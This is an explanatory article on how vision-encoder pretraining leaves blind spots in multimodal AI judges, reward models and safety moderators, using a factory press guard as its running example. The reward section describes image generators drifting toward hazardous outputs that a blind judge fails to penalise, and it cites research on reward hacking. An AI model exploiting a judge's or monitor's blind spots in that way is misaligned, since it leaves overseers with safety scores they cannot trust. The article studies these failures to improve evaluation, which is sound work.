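# How Vision Encoder Pretraining Creates Blind Spots in Multimodal AI Judges

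## What a multimodal judge is and how an image reaches its verdict

A multimodal judge is an AI model that takes an image, usually with some text, and returns a score, a preference or a safety verdict. Developers now use such models for work that would otherwise need human reviewers. Most of these judges depend on a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), which then go into a language model or a similarity calculation. Engineers usually train the encoder beforehand on images paired with captions, and captions leave out most of what is in a picture. This training does little to make the encoder keep details that captions rarely mention, so a judge built on it may miss those details every time. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens and how much of the error comes from the encoder rather than from later stages.

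### The work that judges do

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) write in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that judges filter training data, select outputs, and supply the reward used to train other models. Judges are also used for content moderation.

In *Intern Lumina U2*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a judge for filtering when they trained a model that both interprets and generates images. The judge, from the open Qwen3-VL family, scored every candidate picture for the generation part on aesthetics, image quality, richness of structure and how well it followed its prompt. The team then discarded samples that had illegible or missing text, fell below a cut-off for following the prompt, or fell outside the top range for aesthetics.

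Ranking works differently in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025), where software agents attempt the same desktop task ten times and a system called Behavior Judge picks the best attempt. One model compares the screenshots from before and after each action and writes down what changed. A second model receives the ten resulting narratives, each with its first and last screenshot, and chooses among them. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, choosing among ten attempts by GPT-5 raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%, though these numbers are now old. This judge works mostly from text, so if the first model leaves a detail out of its narrative, the second can't use it unless one of the two screenshots shows it.

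When a judge supplies the reward for training another model, that model learns to produce outputs the judge scores highly. To train an image generator, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, fine-tuned vision-language models to grade pictures from 1 to 5. The reward is the expected grade. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the reward is 4.2. Training compares a group of pictures made from the same prompt and pushes the generator towards those with rewards above the group's average.

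OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a multimodal monitor used for moderation. It checks all text and images going into the generator, checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and blocks anything that violates policy. OpenAI tested all the safeguards together on prompts it designed to provoke violations. For one of the product's two models, 1.09% of those prompts produced an unsafe picture that no safeguard blocked.

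### From photograph to verdict

Two photographs could show the same worker at the same press, a factory machine that stamps metal parts, with the same light and camera position. The safety guard is closed in the first and open in the second, where the worker's hands could reach the moving tool. A safety judge should pass the first and flag the second. A judge that answers "safe" both times gets half the photographs right, which might look tolerable in a table of results, but it has zero pair accuracy, which is the share of image pairs for which a model answers correctly on both images.

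Suppose the judge is Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator, a compact model that returns SAFE or UNSAFE and can apply a policy the operator writes in plain words. In this example, the policy forbids work at a press with an open guard. Singh, Doshi and colleagues built the model by fine-tuning Gemma 3-4B, an open model from Google DeepMind (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, 2026), so it processes the photograph the way Gemma does.

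The image is first resized, because Gemma's encoder accepts only squares of 896 by 896 pixels. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that this can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. In a square picture 3,584 pixels wide, for example, a 100-pixel gap left by the open guard shrinks to 25 pixels. An optional procedure cuts a large image into crops and encodes each one separately.

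Next the system cuts the square into patches. Gemma 3 uses 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, arranged in a 64 by 64 grid (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The gap in the guard is a little under two patches wide. Each patch is 588 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In the usual design, a linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and a transformer then updates each vector with information from the others (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026).

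This transformer is the vision encoder proper. Gemma uses a version of SigLIP with about 417 million parameters. SigLIP's training loss is a variation on that of CLIP, the OpenAI image-and-text model that popularized this kind of training. The encoder outputs 4,096 vectors, one per patch.

The connector then joins the encoder to the language model. In Gemma, it averages each four-by-four block of patches, which leaves 256 vectors, and a linear projection converts these to the width the language model expects. Each vector now represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, and the gap fills about a fifth of one square, if it doesn't straddle two. The gap can survive the averaging, because the patches have already exchanged information and a vector with many dimensions can preserve a small difference, but this isn't guaranteed and has to be measured.

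The 256 vectors enter the language model as patch tokens, next to the tokens of the written policy. In most current models the image comes before the question, and each token can draw only on tokens that precede it. As Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*, the image tokens therefore hold only what the image itself supplies, at every layer. They are the same whether the question is about the guard or the colour of the worker's shirt, so the difference between an open and a closed guard has to be in them already. The language model then predicts its next words, which are the verdict.

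Gemma's developers kept the encoder frozen while they trained the language model, and computed the image vectors in advance. The language model could learn to interpret these vectors, but training could not adjust them to correct its mistakes. Freezing the encoder is common and saves computation. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes pairing a pretrained encoder with a pretrained language model as the usual recipe, and reports that freezing the encoder has essentially no impact on quality. But it measures quality by performance on broad tasks, and the average could stay the same even if a rare distinction, such as the position of a guard, were lost.

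### One vector or many

Gemma's averaging still leaves a grid, but other judges reduce the image to a pooled vector, a single vector that summarises the whole picture. A similarity scorer, for example, computes one pooled vector for the image and one for a text, and returns how closely the two point in the same direction. This method is fast because it doesn't answer a question or write an explanation, and it is used to filter data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) calls filtering with a pretrained model such as OpenAI's CLIP a popular method.

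Let *a* and *b* be the pooled vectors of the two press photographs and *t* the vector of any text, all scaled to length 1. The photographs' scores are a·t and b·t, which differ by at most the distance between *a* and *b*. Because of this weakness in the design, two photographs that the encoder places close together will get similar scores for any text, even "a press with its guard open".

Some pipelines refine the score. *TuringViT* (2026) describes a relative score, which penalizes a caption that would fit other images equally well. "A worker at a press" would be penalized because it fits both photographs. But the relative score is still computed from an encoder's vectors, so it can only reflect differences that those vectors contain.

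In generative judges, such as Nemotron, the language model reads the patch tokens and writes the score or verdict as text. The bound above doesn't apply to them. A small difference in one token out of 256 can, in principle, decide the answer, and the policy can direct attention to the right region after the image has been encoded. But like similarity scorers, they depend on the vectors the vision encoder produces. If the patch tokens for the open and the closed guard were identical, then under the same policy the judge would have to treat the photographs alike, however capable its language model.

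### How a miss becomes a blind spot

Most of the encoders at issue are trained with a contrastive or a captioning objective. A contrastive objective pulls an image's vector towards the vector of its caption and away from the vectors of other captions. A captioning objective makes a decoder, a network that produces text, predict the words of the caption from the image. Neither objective requires the encoder to reconstruct the image's pixels. Yu and colleagues give this as a reason for not using SigLIP unaltered in their own system, though they say encoders of its kind align well with text.

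An encoder can satisfy either training objective with shortcut features, which are easy cues that fail on the task of interest. A heavy machine and a person in overalls are enough to match either press photograph with "a worker operating a press", but these cues are the same whether the guard is open or closed.

The language model also has a weakness, its language prior, which is the answer it would favor based on text alone. If most writing about presses describes them in proper use, the prior for the guard is probably "closed".

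A blind spot is a class of visual difference that a judge misses repeatedly and predictably rather than at random. Suppose two judges each miss one hazard in ten. The first misses at random, so a majority vote over three independent looks cuts its miss rate from 10% to 2.8% (the reduction is smaller in practice, because repeated looks by one model are never quite independent). The second catches everything except open guards, which make up a tenth of the hazards in the test. It misses them on every look, so repeated looks don't lower its miss rate.

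Adding a second, different judge can help. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares ways to improve image generators, grades pictures with both a vision-language model and an object detector because the two can make different mistakes. It also uses human labellers as a further check. A second judge helps less the more it resembles the first, and two language models on top of the same encoder may well miss the same errors.

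A blind spot does the most damage when the judge's scores are used as a reward. The generator described earlier, which learns from scores within a group, might be trained to draw safe factories. A judge that catches open guards nine times in ten still gives closed guards the higher reward on average, so over many groups training still moves towards closed guards, only a little more slowly. If the judge is blind to guards, the average difference in reward is zero and training does not favour closed ones. If an open guard also shows more of the machine and the judge rewards detail, the generator will drift towards open guards. Something similar happens with real reward models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used rewards for aesthetics, human preference and image-text alignment each introduce their own bias, and that they also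 share a "universal blind spot", a kind of faulty output that keeps appearing whichever reward is used.

Khanbayov and Kurban observe that the same judge often controls both what reaches users and what trains the next model, so an error can affect both. It can also distort safety measurements. OpenAI notes that the automated labels behind its safety figures may contain errors. Random errors in these labels would make a figure like 1.09% less precise, but a blind spot shared by the monitor and the labeller would lower it, because the pictures both missed would not be counted.

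### Where the evidence goes missing

When a judge passes the photograph with the open guard, the evidence can have gone missing in three places.

The visual evidence may never have been encoded, which Veikherman and colleagues call a representation failure. They look for the evidence in the image tokens inside the language model, so evidence that survived the encoder but was lost in the connector's averaging would also count. Rewriting the policy is useless in these cases because the judge lacks the evidence it needs. Only a better encoder, a better connector or a closer crop would help.

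The tokens for the two photographs can also differ in a usable way while the verdict stays the same. This is a utilization failure, in which the evidence is encoded but does not determine the answer. The wrong verdict looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal vectors to tell them apart. The two failures also need different repairs, because a new encoder would do little for a judge that already fails to use the information it has.

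The last possibility is that the judge detects what the image shows but gives the text more weight. This is technically a utilization failure, but it deserves separate treatment because judges, more than other models, receive text that argues for a conclusion. Suppose the photograph comes with an inspection note stating that the guard was closed throughout the shift. A judge may detect the gap but still accept the note. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) test for a related failure in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*. They insert a misreading of the image into an answer's reasoning, leave the final answer correct, and check whether the judge still prefers the version without the error.

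From the outside, it is hard to tell whether the text outweighed the image or the judge never took the image in. Khanbayov and Kurban treat the question as contested, because when a verdict fails to follow a change in the image, some studies attribute this to perception and others to how the model weighs the image against the text. For the press, a simple first check is to remove the inspection note and run the judge again. If the verdict switches to UNSAFE for the open guard and stays SAFE for the closed one, the image tokens contained the evidence even when the note was present.

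## What contrastive training keeps and discards

A vision encoder keeps the information its training rewards, and most of the encoders at issue are trained with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each text, which was slow because people write all sorts of things next to a picture. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its text as a whole. This made training about four times as efficient as predicting even an unordered list of the words, but it also meant that the encoder no longer had to account for every word.

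### The InfoNCE loss

Training takes N image-text pairs at a time. For CLIP, N was 32,768. The image encoder turns image i into a pooled vector xᵢ and a text encoder turns text j into a vector yⱼ, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product xᵢ·yⱼ measures how similar they are. The InfoNCE loss for image i is

−ln [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all N texts in the batch, and τ, the temperature, is a positive number that the model learns. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text, so the loss is zero when the model is certain and right. CLIP computes the same loss in the other direction, choosing the right image for text i among the N images, and averages the two.

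A model that guesses at random has a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. At that cap, if the right text leads every other text by 0.15 in similarity, the loss for that image is about 0.01 and can fall almost no further. Most of the other 32,767 texts describe something unrelated, such as a dog or a wedding, so recognizing a worker and a press may be enough to reach that lead. A further detail lowers the loss only if it helps to separate the image's own text from the other texts in the batch, or the text's own image from the other images.

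SigLIP uses a variant from *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), which replaces the choice among N candidates with N² yes-or-no decisions. For each combination of image i and text j, the model computes s = xᵢ·yⱼ/τ + b, and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−z·s)), where z is 1 if the two belong together and −1 if they don't. Training adds up all N² terms and divides by N. The learned offset b starts at −10 so that the model initially predicts "no", which is correct for almost all combinations. Each combination has its own term, so the computation never has to compare one text with the whole batch, which saves memory. The variant also gives better results in batches below about 16,000 pairs, but the same details help the model match images with texts.

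### The price of missing the guard

Suppose the two press photographs are in the same batch, with the captions "a press with its guard open" and "a press with its guard closed". An encoder that doesn't register the guard gives both photographs the same vector. When the model matches the open-guard caption to an image, it therefore gives both photographs the same probability, which can't exceed one half. The loss is then at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69. When the model matches photographs to captions, it splits the probability between the two captions in the same way for both photographs, so the loss averaged over the photographs is again at least ln 2. An encoder that registers the guard could bring all these losses close to zero, so missing the guard adds about 0.69 to the loss per item. Under the sigmoid loss, the same argument gives an increase twice as large.

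If this happens to one item in 10,000, it adds about 0.00007 to the average loss. Even one in 10,000 is a high estimate. If CLIP's batches are random draws from its 400 million pairs, any two given photographs share a batch about once in 12,000 times. To reach one in 10,000, practically every picture in the data would need a near-identical picture whose caption pointed out the difference. Registering the guard also helps to distinguish the photograph from less similar pictures of presses whose captions mention a closed guard, but there are probably few such pictures.

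Larger batches would put twins in the same batch more often. But when Zhai and colleagues trained both encoders together, the sigmoid loss worked best with batches of about 32,000 pairs, and a batch of 307,000 made results worse. Their benchmarks measured broad recognition and retrieval, so the results don't establish whether the model got better at encoding details like the guard.

If captions never mention guards and both photographs are captioned "a worker operating a press", the loss is ln 2 whether or not the encoder registers the guard, because the two captions are identical. Missing the guard therefore adds nothing to the loss. Registering it might even make matching slightly worse, because the pooled vector has a fixed length, and any part of it that records the guard can't be used to match the caption.

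An encoder can retain a detail even when the contrastive loss doesn't reward it. If the encoder learns to respond to edges and metal surfaces for other reasons, it may respond to the guard as well. The loss also applies only to the pooled vector, so the patch tokens may retain more detail than that vector does.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of the zero-cost case in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. In their model, variables such as shape, size and colour determine the image, while the caption omits some of these and gets others wrong at random. The best possible encoder then produces vectors that depend only on the variables that captions report reliably. The proof assumes that captions always omit the same variables and that every variable is continuous. It also replaces InfoNCE with a simpler loss that rewards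 keeping matching vectors close and spreading all vectors out. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses can have different optima. They also point out that the effect can be useful, because an encoder that ignores lighting, which captions may never mention, will cope better when the lighting changes. The same mechanism can make a safety judge's encoder ignore details the judge needs, if captions leave them out.

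Trained models show signs of this too. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) confirms that contrastive models are biased towards objects, and relates the bias to captions carrying less information than images.

### Feature suppression

An encoder can also drop a feature for reasons unrelated to captions. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examines image-only contrastive learning, where each matching pair is two randomly altered copies of one picture.

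One analysis treats an image as the product of several independent features, such as colour, shape and texture. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its output vectors is the same for every value of that feature. For example, if photographs with open guards and photographs with closed guards have the same distribution of vectors, you can't tell from a vector alone whether the guard is open. Two photographs that differ only in the guard could still get different vectors, as long as the differences cancel out over all photographs. An encoder distinguishes a feature if different values always produce vectors in separate regions. Many encoders would neither suppress nor distinguish a given feature.

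In Proposition 1, the number of wrong candidates goes to infinity, and the loss splits into two parts. The first is lowest when both copies of a picture get the same vector, and the second is lowest when the vectors of different pictures spread evenly over the sphere of all vectors of length 1. Robinson and colleagues assume that the values of each feature also spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension. Under this assumption, an encoder that outputs only the value of one feature, such as texture, minimizes both parts, and so does an encoder that outputs only shape. So for any feature, an encoder that suppresses it and an encoder that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss.

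The assumption is strong because it requires every feature to be rich enough to identify a picture by itself. The position of a guard isn't that rich, and an encoder that recorded nothing else would do badly. But the part of the result that matters for the press still holds, because an encoder needs only one other feature that rich to ignore the guard and still be optimal. Proposition 1 therefore means that a low loss can't guarantee that an encoder has recorded a particular feature, though it doesn't predict that training will produce an encoder that leaves one out.

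Proposition 2 keeps the assumption and adds a condition: the matching pair and all the wrong candidates share the same values for some set of features. Every encoder that minimizes the loss then suppresses those features, because they can't help tell the candidates apart. This complicates the remedy of filling batches with nearly identical examples. An encoder trained only on photographs of presses that differ in their guards would learn about guards, but nothing in its training would require it to tell a press from a lathe.

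To see whether such conflicts arise in practice, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images with ten possible colours, shapes and textures. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify each feature from the encoders' vectors. When an encoder had a lower loss, the classifier tended to identify colour better but shape and texture worse. Similarly, in seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, a lower loss tended to make the digits easier to identify and the photographed objects harder.

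These are correlations across encoders with different settings, so they don't prove that lowering the loss causes the damage. Temperature had a large effect. At high temperatures the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly, and at low temperatures shape and texture improved while colour got worse. Colour is the easy feature because a linear classifier can read it well even from an encoder with random weights.

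It's unclear how far this applies to CLIP. Captions name objects, and an object's name often depends on its shape, so training with captions may reward shape more than training with altered copies does. This would not help with the shape of a guard that no caption names.

Robinson and colleagues also proposed a remedy, implicit feature modification. During training, it lowers the similarity of the matching pair and raises the similarity of the wrong ones, so that the features the encoder already relies on are not quite enough to tell them apart. On Trifeature, this improved the readout of all three features at all three temperatures they tried.

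### Minimal sufficiency and synthetic shortcuts

*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for images with several captions, each mentioning something different. In its example, one caption mentions some boats and a red car, and another mentions the boats and a car on a street.

An image's representation is sufficient for a caption if it retains everything the image and the caption have in common. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. If v is the image, c the caption and z the representation, sufficiency means I(z; c) = I(v; c). A minimally sufficient representation is a sufficient one that contains as little information about the image as possible. For the caption about the red car, it would record the boats and the red car and drop the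 street. A task-optimal representation is sufficient for all of the image's captions, so it would keep the street too.

Bleeker and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that contrastive training produces minimally sufficient representations of images, and never task-optimal ones. This is weaker than it sounds because the argument assumes that each training step makes the representation minimally sufficient for the current caption, although, as they note, the loss has no explicit compression term. Over the whole of training, each image is also paired with all of its captions, which favours keeping both the colour and the street. Even a task-optimal representation only has to contain what at least one caption mentions, so it can leave out the guard if none of them mentions it.

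Their experiment is more convincing. They assigned a unique number to each image in Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two standard collections of captioned photographs. They drew the number across the top of the image and added it to the end of each caption. The number is unrelated to what the image shows, but it is enough to match every image to its captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, on them from scratch.

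The table shows how well the models matched images and captions with the numbers removed. The score is the recall sum, which adds the percentages of searches that find a correct match in the top 1, top 5 and top 10 results, both from image to caption and from caption to image. The maximum is 600.

| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers, plus latent target decoding | With numbers, plus implicit feature modification |
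|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

When the test images and captions had numbers, both models got a perfect score. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored close to zero, so it had learned to read the digits and practically nothing else. CLIP fell below its score before any fine-tuning, so it had lost the use of features it already had. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the presence of digits alone doesn't explain the low scores.

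This problem is different from incomplete captions. The captions still described the boats and the car, but the models stopped using those descriptions because an easier cue was enough. The encoder may therefore learn nothing about guards from a caption that mentions an open one if something else already identifies the picture.

The table also shows two attempted remedies. Latent target decoding adds a second task, in which the model must reconstruct the meaning of a caption from the caption's vector, so that the text encoder can't discard most of the words. It helped both models. Implicit feature modification helped CLIP even more but did nothing for VSE++. The runs with implicit feature modification had their own baselines, which differ from the ones shown by at most 10 points. Neither method brought either model back to the score it had when trained without numbers.

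Few real photographs contain a serial number that the caption repeats, so the size of these drops is limited evidence about ordinary pretraining. Weaker versions of the shortcut probably occur, for example when a caption repeats the brand name printed on a package.

### Short captions and long ones

Most training captions are short, which leaves little room to mention a detail such as a guard. Many of the texts in CLIP's data are a single sentence. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) report in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that captions in MS-COCO average 13.5 tokens (words or parts of words). They argue that training on such short captions biases a model towards simple descriptions of the most prominent objects.

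Fine-tuning CLIP on longer captions, as Long-CLIP does with detailed descriptions averaging about 170 tokens, may not solve the problem. Detailed descriptions, whether people or language models write them, usually open with a sentence that sums up the picture. This sentence is often enough to identify the image, so it can act as a shortcut in the same way as Bleeker's numbers.

Lavoie and colleagues tested this on DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long descriptions, by having Long-CLIP find the image that fits a description. Swapping the description's first and fourth sentences lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. Removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points, though part of that drop is expected because removing a summary also removes information. Encoders without the long-caption training also depended on the opening words. Putting "This is a photo." in front of a description lowered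 accuracy for all four models they tried, especially for SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

These tests all examine the text encoder, but they matter for vision because training pulls the image vector toward the text vector. If the fourth sentence of a caption mentions an open guard but barely changes the text vector, training does little to make the image encoder represent the guard.

Lavoie and colleagues propose DeBias-CLIP, which trains on the full description together with a second version that leaves out the summary, keeps a random selection of the other sentences and moves them to later positions. Leaving out the summary accounted for most of the improvement on long descriptions. It raised accuracy from 82.7% to 92.6% on Urban1k, a test with detailed descriptions of street scenes. Mila, the institute where several of the researchers are based, summarises the work in *Why Vision-Language Models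 Are Shortsighted*. In an example there, the new model finds the right picture using details like the colour of a cat's paws. So a pooled vector can hold such details if the model needs them to match images with their training captions. Some of the bias remained. Swapping the first and fourth sentences still lowered the new model's score by 3.5 points when it started from CLIP, and by more than 6 points when it started from SigLIP or SigLIP 2.

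### The centre of the picture

An object's position in the image also matters. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on photographs of a small object and a piece of furniture, such as a pot and a chair. The object was either on the furniture, near the centre of the picture, or beside or under it, away from the centre. The models chose among four descriptions: the object alone, the furniture alone, both, or something unrelated. All 17 did worse when the object was off-centre. The larger version of the original CLIP had the smallest gap, with 94.2% correct in the centre and 76.7% elsewhere. SigLIP fell from 97.1% to 69.6%, and the large, higher-resolution version of EVA-02, another CLIP variant, fell from 89.5% to 33.5%.

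An object under a chair may be harder to recognize for reasons other than its position, so Chew and colleagues also made artificial images in which they controlled the object's size and moved it around a grid. The models they tested on these images still did worse when the object was away from the centre.

A likely explanation is that photographers put their subject in the middle and captions name the subject, so the contrastive loss mostly rewards the pooled vector for representing what is in the middle. Information about the rest of the picture seems to disappear late in the encoder. Many CLIP models compute the pooled vector with a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches through attention. Chew and colleagues found that in the last layer, the class token attended mostly to the central region, while patch tokens still attended to objects near the edge. When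 they broke the pooled vector down into concepts, "dog" was among the strongest for a dog in the centre of the picture and vanished for a dog at the edge. This evidence comes from attention maps and individual examples, and only from models with a class token. SigLIP has no class token and may lose the object in some other way.

Chew and colleagues tried to correct the bias without retraining. In one method, an object detector draws red boxes around whatever it finds. This raised the off-centre accuracy of the large, higher-resolution EVA-02 by 40 points, but it did not improve that of the larger original CLIP and lowered that of the smaller one by 10 points. The method also depends on the detector finding the right thing, and an object detector may not draw a box where a guard is missing. Another method removes the class token's attention to itself and redistributes it over the patches.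 Chew and colleagues describe this method as more consistent, but it works only for models that have a class token.

For this reason, a judge that scores images by similarity may miss a hazard near the edge of the picture. A generative judge takes the patch tokens as input, so it doesn't necessarily have the same bias.

### Whether larger models help

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests whether larger models rely less on easy cues, using 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In the first benchmark, CelebA, models judge whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the misleading cue. In the second, UrbanCars, they judge whether a car is a city type or a country type. Its composite pictures contain two misleading cues, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a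 cow. The paper reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of answer and cues a model handles worst. A pickup truck on a city street next to a traffic light is one difficult combination.

Model size helped less on datasets with more misleading cues. The rank correlation between size and accuracy (0 means no relationship) was 0.68 on ImageNet (a standard test of object recognition), 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. A different set of text prompts raised the UrbanCars figure to 0.19, still low. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger versions gained 2.6 points on ImageNet on average and lost 4.2 points on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars loss wasn't consistent, since accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, but the swings were large. In one series of SigLIP 2 models, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% for the base version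 to 34.4% for the large one. Guessing would give 50%, so on its worst combination of car and surroundings, the large version was following the surroundings and not the car.

Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on pictures where both cues agreed with the car, but at only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models appear to get better at exploiting context. A press with an open guard in a clean, well-lit factory presents the same kind of conflict, because the guard is a hazard but everything around the press suggests safety.

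The amount of training data predicted performance better than model size did, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection, citing a curated dataset whose models averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars and an unfiltered one of similar size whose models averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole gap to curation, but these averages come from different kinds of models. A closer comparison in their results is between two datasets of about a billion pairs from the same source, one unfiltered and the other filtered by CLIP similarity scores. Average ImageNet accuracy was 54.0% for the unfiltered dataset and 77.3% for the filtered one, while the UrbanCars average was 62.0% for both. These averages may also mix different models, but the pattern is what one would expect if the CLIP model used for filtering, which is itself contrastive, can't score details that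 its own vectors leave out.

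## What captioning training keeps and discards

A model trained on captioning has to predict every word of a caption, which is harder than picking the right caption out of a batch, as in contrastive training. Radford and colleagues gave up captioning because it was too slow, but some encoders now train on it alone, and others, such as SigLIP 2, combine it with a contrastive loss. With captioning, a word like "open" at the end of a caption affects training directly, though usually by very little.

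### The captioning loss

The vision encoder turns the image into patch tokens, and a decoder reads them while it predicts the caption one token at a time. For an image I and a caption made up of the tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σₜ ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I)

Each term is the cross-entropy for one token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gives to the correct token. The term is zero if that probability is one, and 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if it is one half. To predict each token, the decoder receives the caption's true earlier tokens as input, even where it would have predicted different ones.

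Suppose a caption begins "a press with its guard" and the next word is "closed" or "open". If the guard is closed in 95% of captions that mention one, a decoder that ignores the image minimizes its loss by giving "closed" a probability of 0.95. Its loss is −ln 0.95, or 0.05 nats, when the guard is closed and −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, when it is open, for an average of about 0.20 nats. An encoder that registers the guard's position could eliminate this loss. But if only one caption in 1,000 mentions guards, that reduces the average loss by about 0.0002 nats per caption.

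A contrastive loss heavily penalizes missing the guard only when the batch contains a very similar photograph, whereas a captioning loss penalizes it on every caption that mentions a guard. Even so, the encoder can lower the captioning loss much more by learning other things. A word to which the decoder gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 nats to the loss. If learning to recognize some new object made one such word certain in one of every 1,000 captions, the loss would fall by 0.0046 nats per caption, 23 times as much as it would from learning to see the guard.

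### Early words and late words

Some words in a caption teach the encoder more than others. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) explains that a decoder relies heavily on the image to predict the first few words, but can rely more and more on the preceding words after that. Before the first word, all its information about the picture comes from the encoder. After "a worker operating a", the text already limits which nouns are likely. After "an unsafe press with its guard", the word "open" is almost certain from the text alone, so predicting it teaches the encoder almost nothing about what an open guard looks like.

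They call ordinary captioning Cap and their remedy CapPa. For 75% of the training examples, CapPa hides the whole caption from the decoder, which has to predict all the words at once, each in its right position, from the image alone. The other 25% use ordinary captioning.

The loss implies that parallel prediction helps with some details more than others. In ordinary captioning, whatever a caption reveals about the guard counts only once. If "unsafe" has already revealed that the guard is open, "open" adds nothing. In parallel prediction, both words count in full because the decoder receives neither as input. CapPa therefore increases the reward for encoding anything that several words in a caption depend on, such as the type of scene. In "a press with its guard open", however, only the last word depends on the guard's position, and the earlier words don't reveal it. If the encoder misses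 the guard, the loss on that word is about 3.0 nats higher under either method.

The results are at least consistent with this. CapPa was better than Cap at recognizing objects from ten labelled examples per class, scoring 59.1% against 57.2% on ImageNet and 86.5% against 83.7% on pet breeds. Both scored 62.2% on questions about printed text in pictures.

*Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning* (by Feng, Wei and Owens, 2025) removes the effect of word order more thoroughly. It hides a random share of each caption's words, between half and all, and trains the decoder to predict them, so a word's influence on the encoder no longer depends on its position. This made little difference to accuracy. With a medium-sized encoder trained on 12 million web images, linear classifiers averaged 77.2% accuracy over five datasets, against 77.4% for ordinary captioning. Hiding every word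 every time, as CapPa does for most of its examples, worked less well than varying the share. Tschannen and colleagues also tried reversing half of the captions, which should make the last words as informative as the first, and found no improvement. The signal is uneven in theory, but that doesn't seem to be what limits these encoders.

### The matched comparison of 2023

Earlier comparisons of captioning and contrastive training had changed other things besides the training objective. Tschannen and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder on the same billion web images and their alt-texts (the descriptions that websites attach to images), for up to nine billion examples. The models were close in size, with 192 million parameters for captioning and 197 million for contrastive, and took about the same computing time to train. The team froze each encoder and trained a new decoder on top of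 it to classify images, write captions and answer questions.

The table gives accuracy in percent. VQAv2 and GQA are sets of general questions about photographs. The table includes OpenAI's original CLIP for reference, since it was trained on different data.

| Frozen encoder | Questions about printed text | VQAv2 | GQA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 62.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| CapPa | 62.2 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 81.3 |
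| Contrastive, same data | 56.5 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 81.4 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 60.0 | 67.8 | 57.5 | 81.6 |

Captioning had its clearest advantage in reading, where it led by 5.7 points. One likely reason is that alt-text often repeats words printed in the picture, such as a title or a brand, and a model has to read those words to predict them. On general questions the lead was less than 2 points, and CLIP, which was trained on different data, beat both captioners on GQA.

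The gap was wider when the researchers attached the encoders to T5, a pretrained language model, and trained only the layers connecting the two. CapPa then scored 57.8% on printed text and 63.3% on VQAv2, against 50.2% and 56.8% for the contrastive encoder. This setup is closer to that of a generative judge, which developers usually build from a pretrained language model, though they normally train the language model further.

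The comparison also helps explain why captioning did so poorly in tests by Radford and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50, an older type of vision network. Tschannen and colleagues found that captioning fell furthest behind with that type. The gap was narrower with transformers that cut the image into small patches. These results are now dated, and they apply to small encoders that saw images of only 224 by 224 pixels. They established that captioning is a serious alternative, especially for reading text, but none of these benchmarks measures details that captions leave out.

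### A word-order test that needs no image

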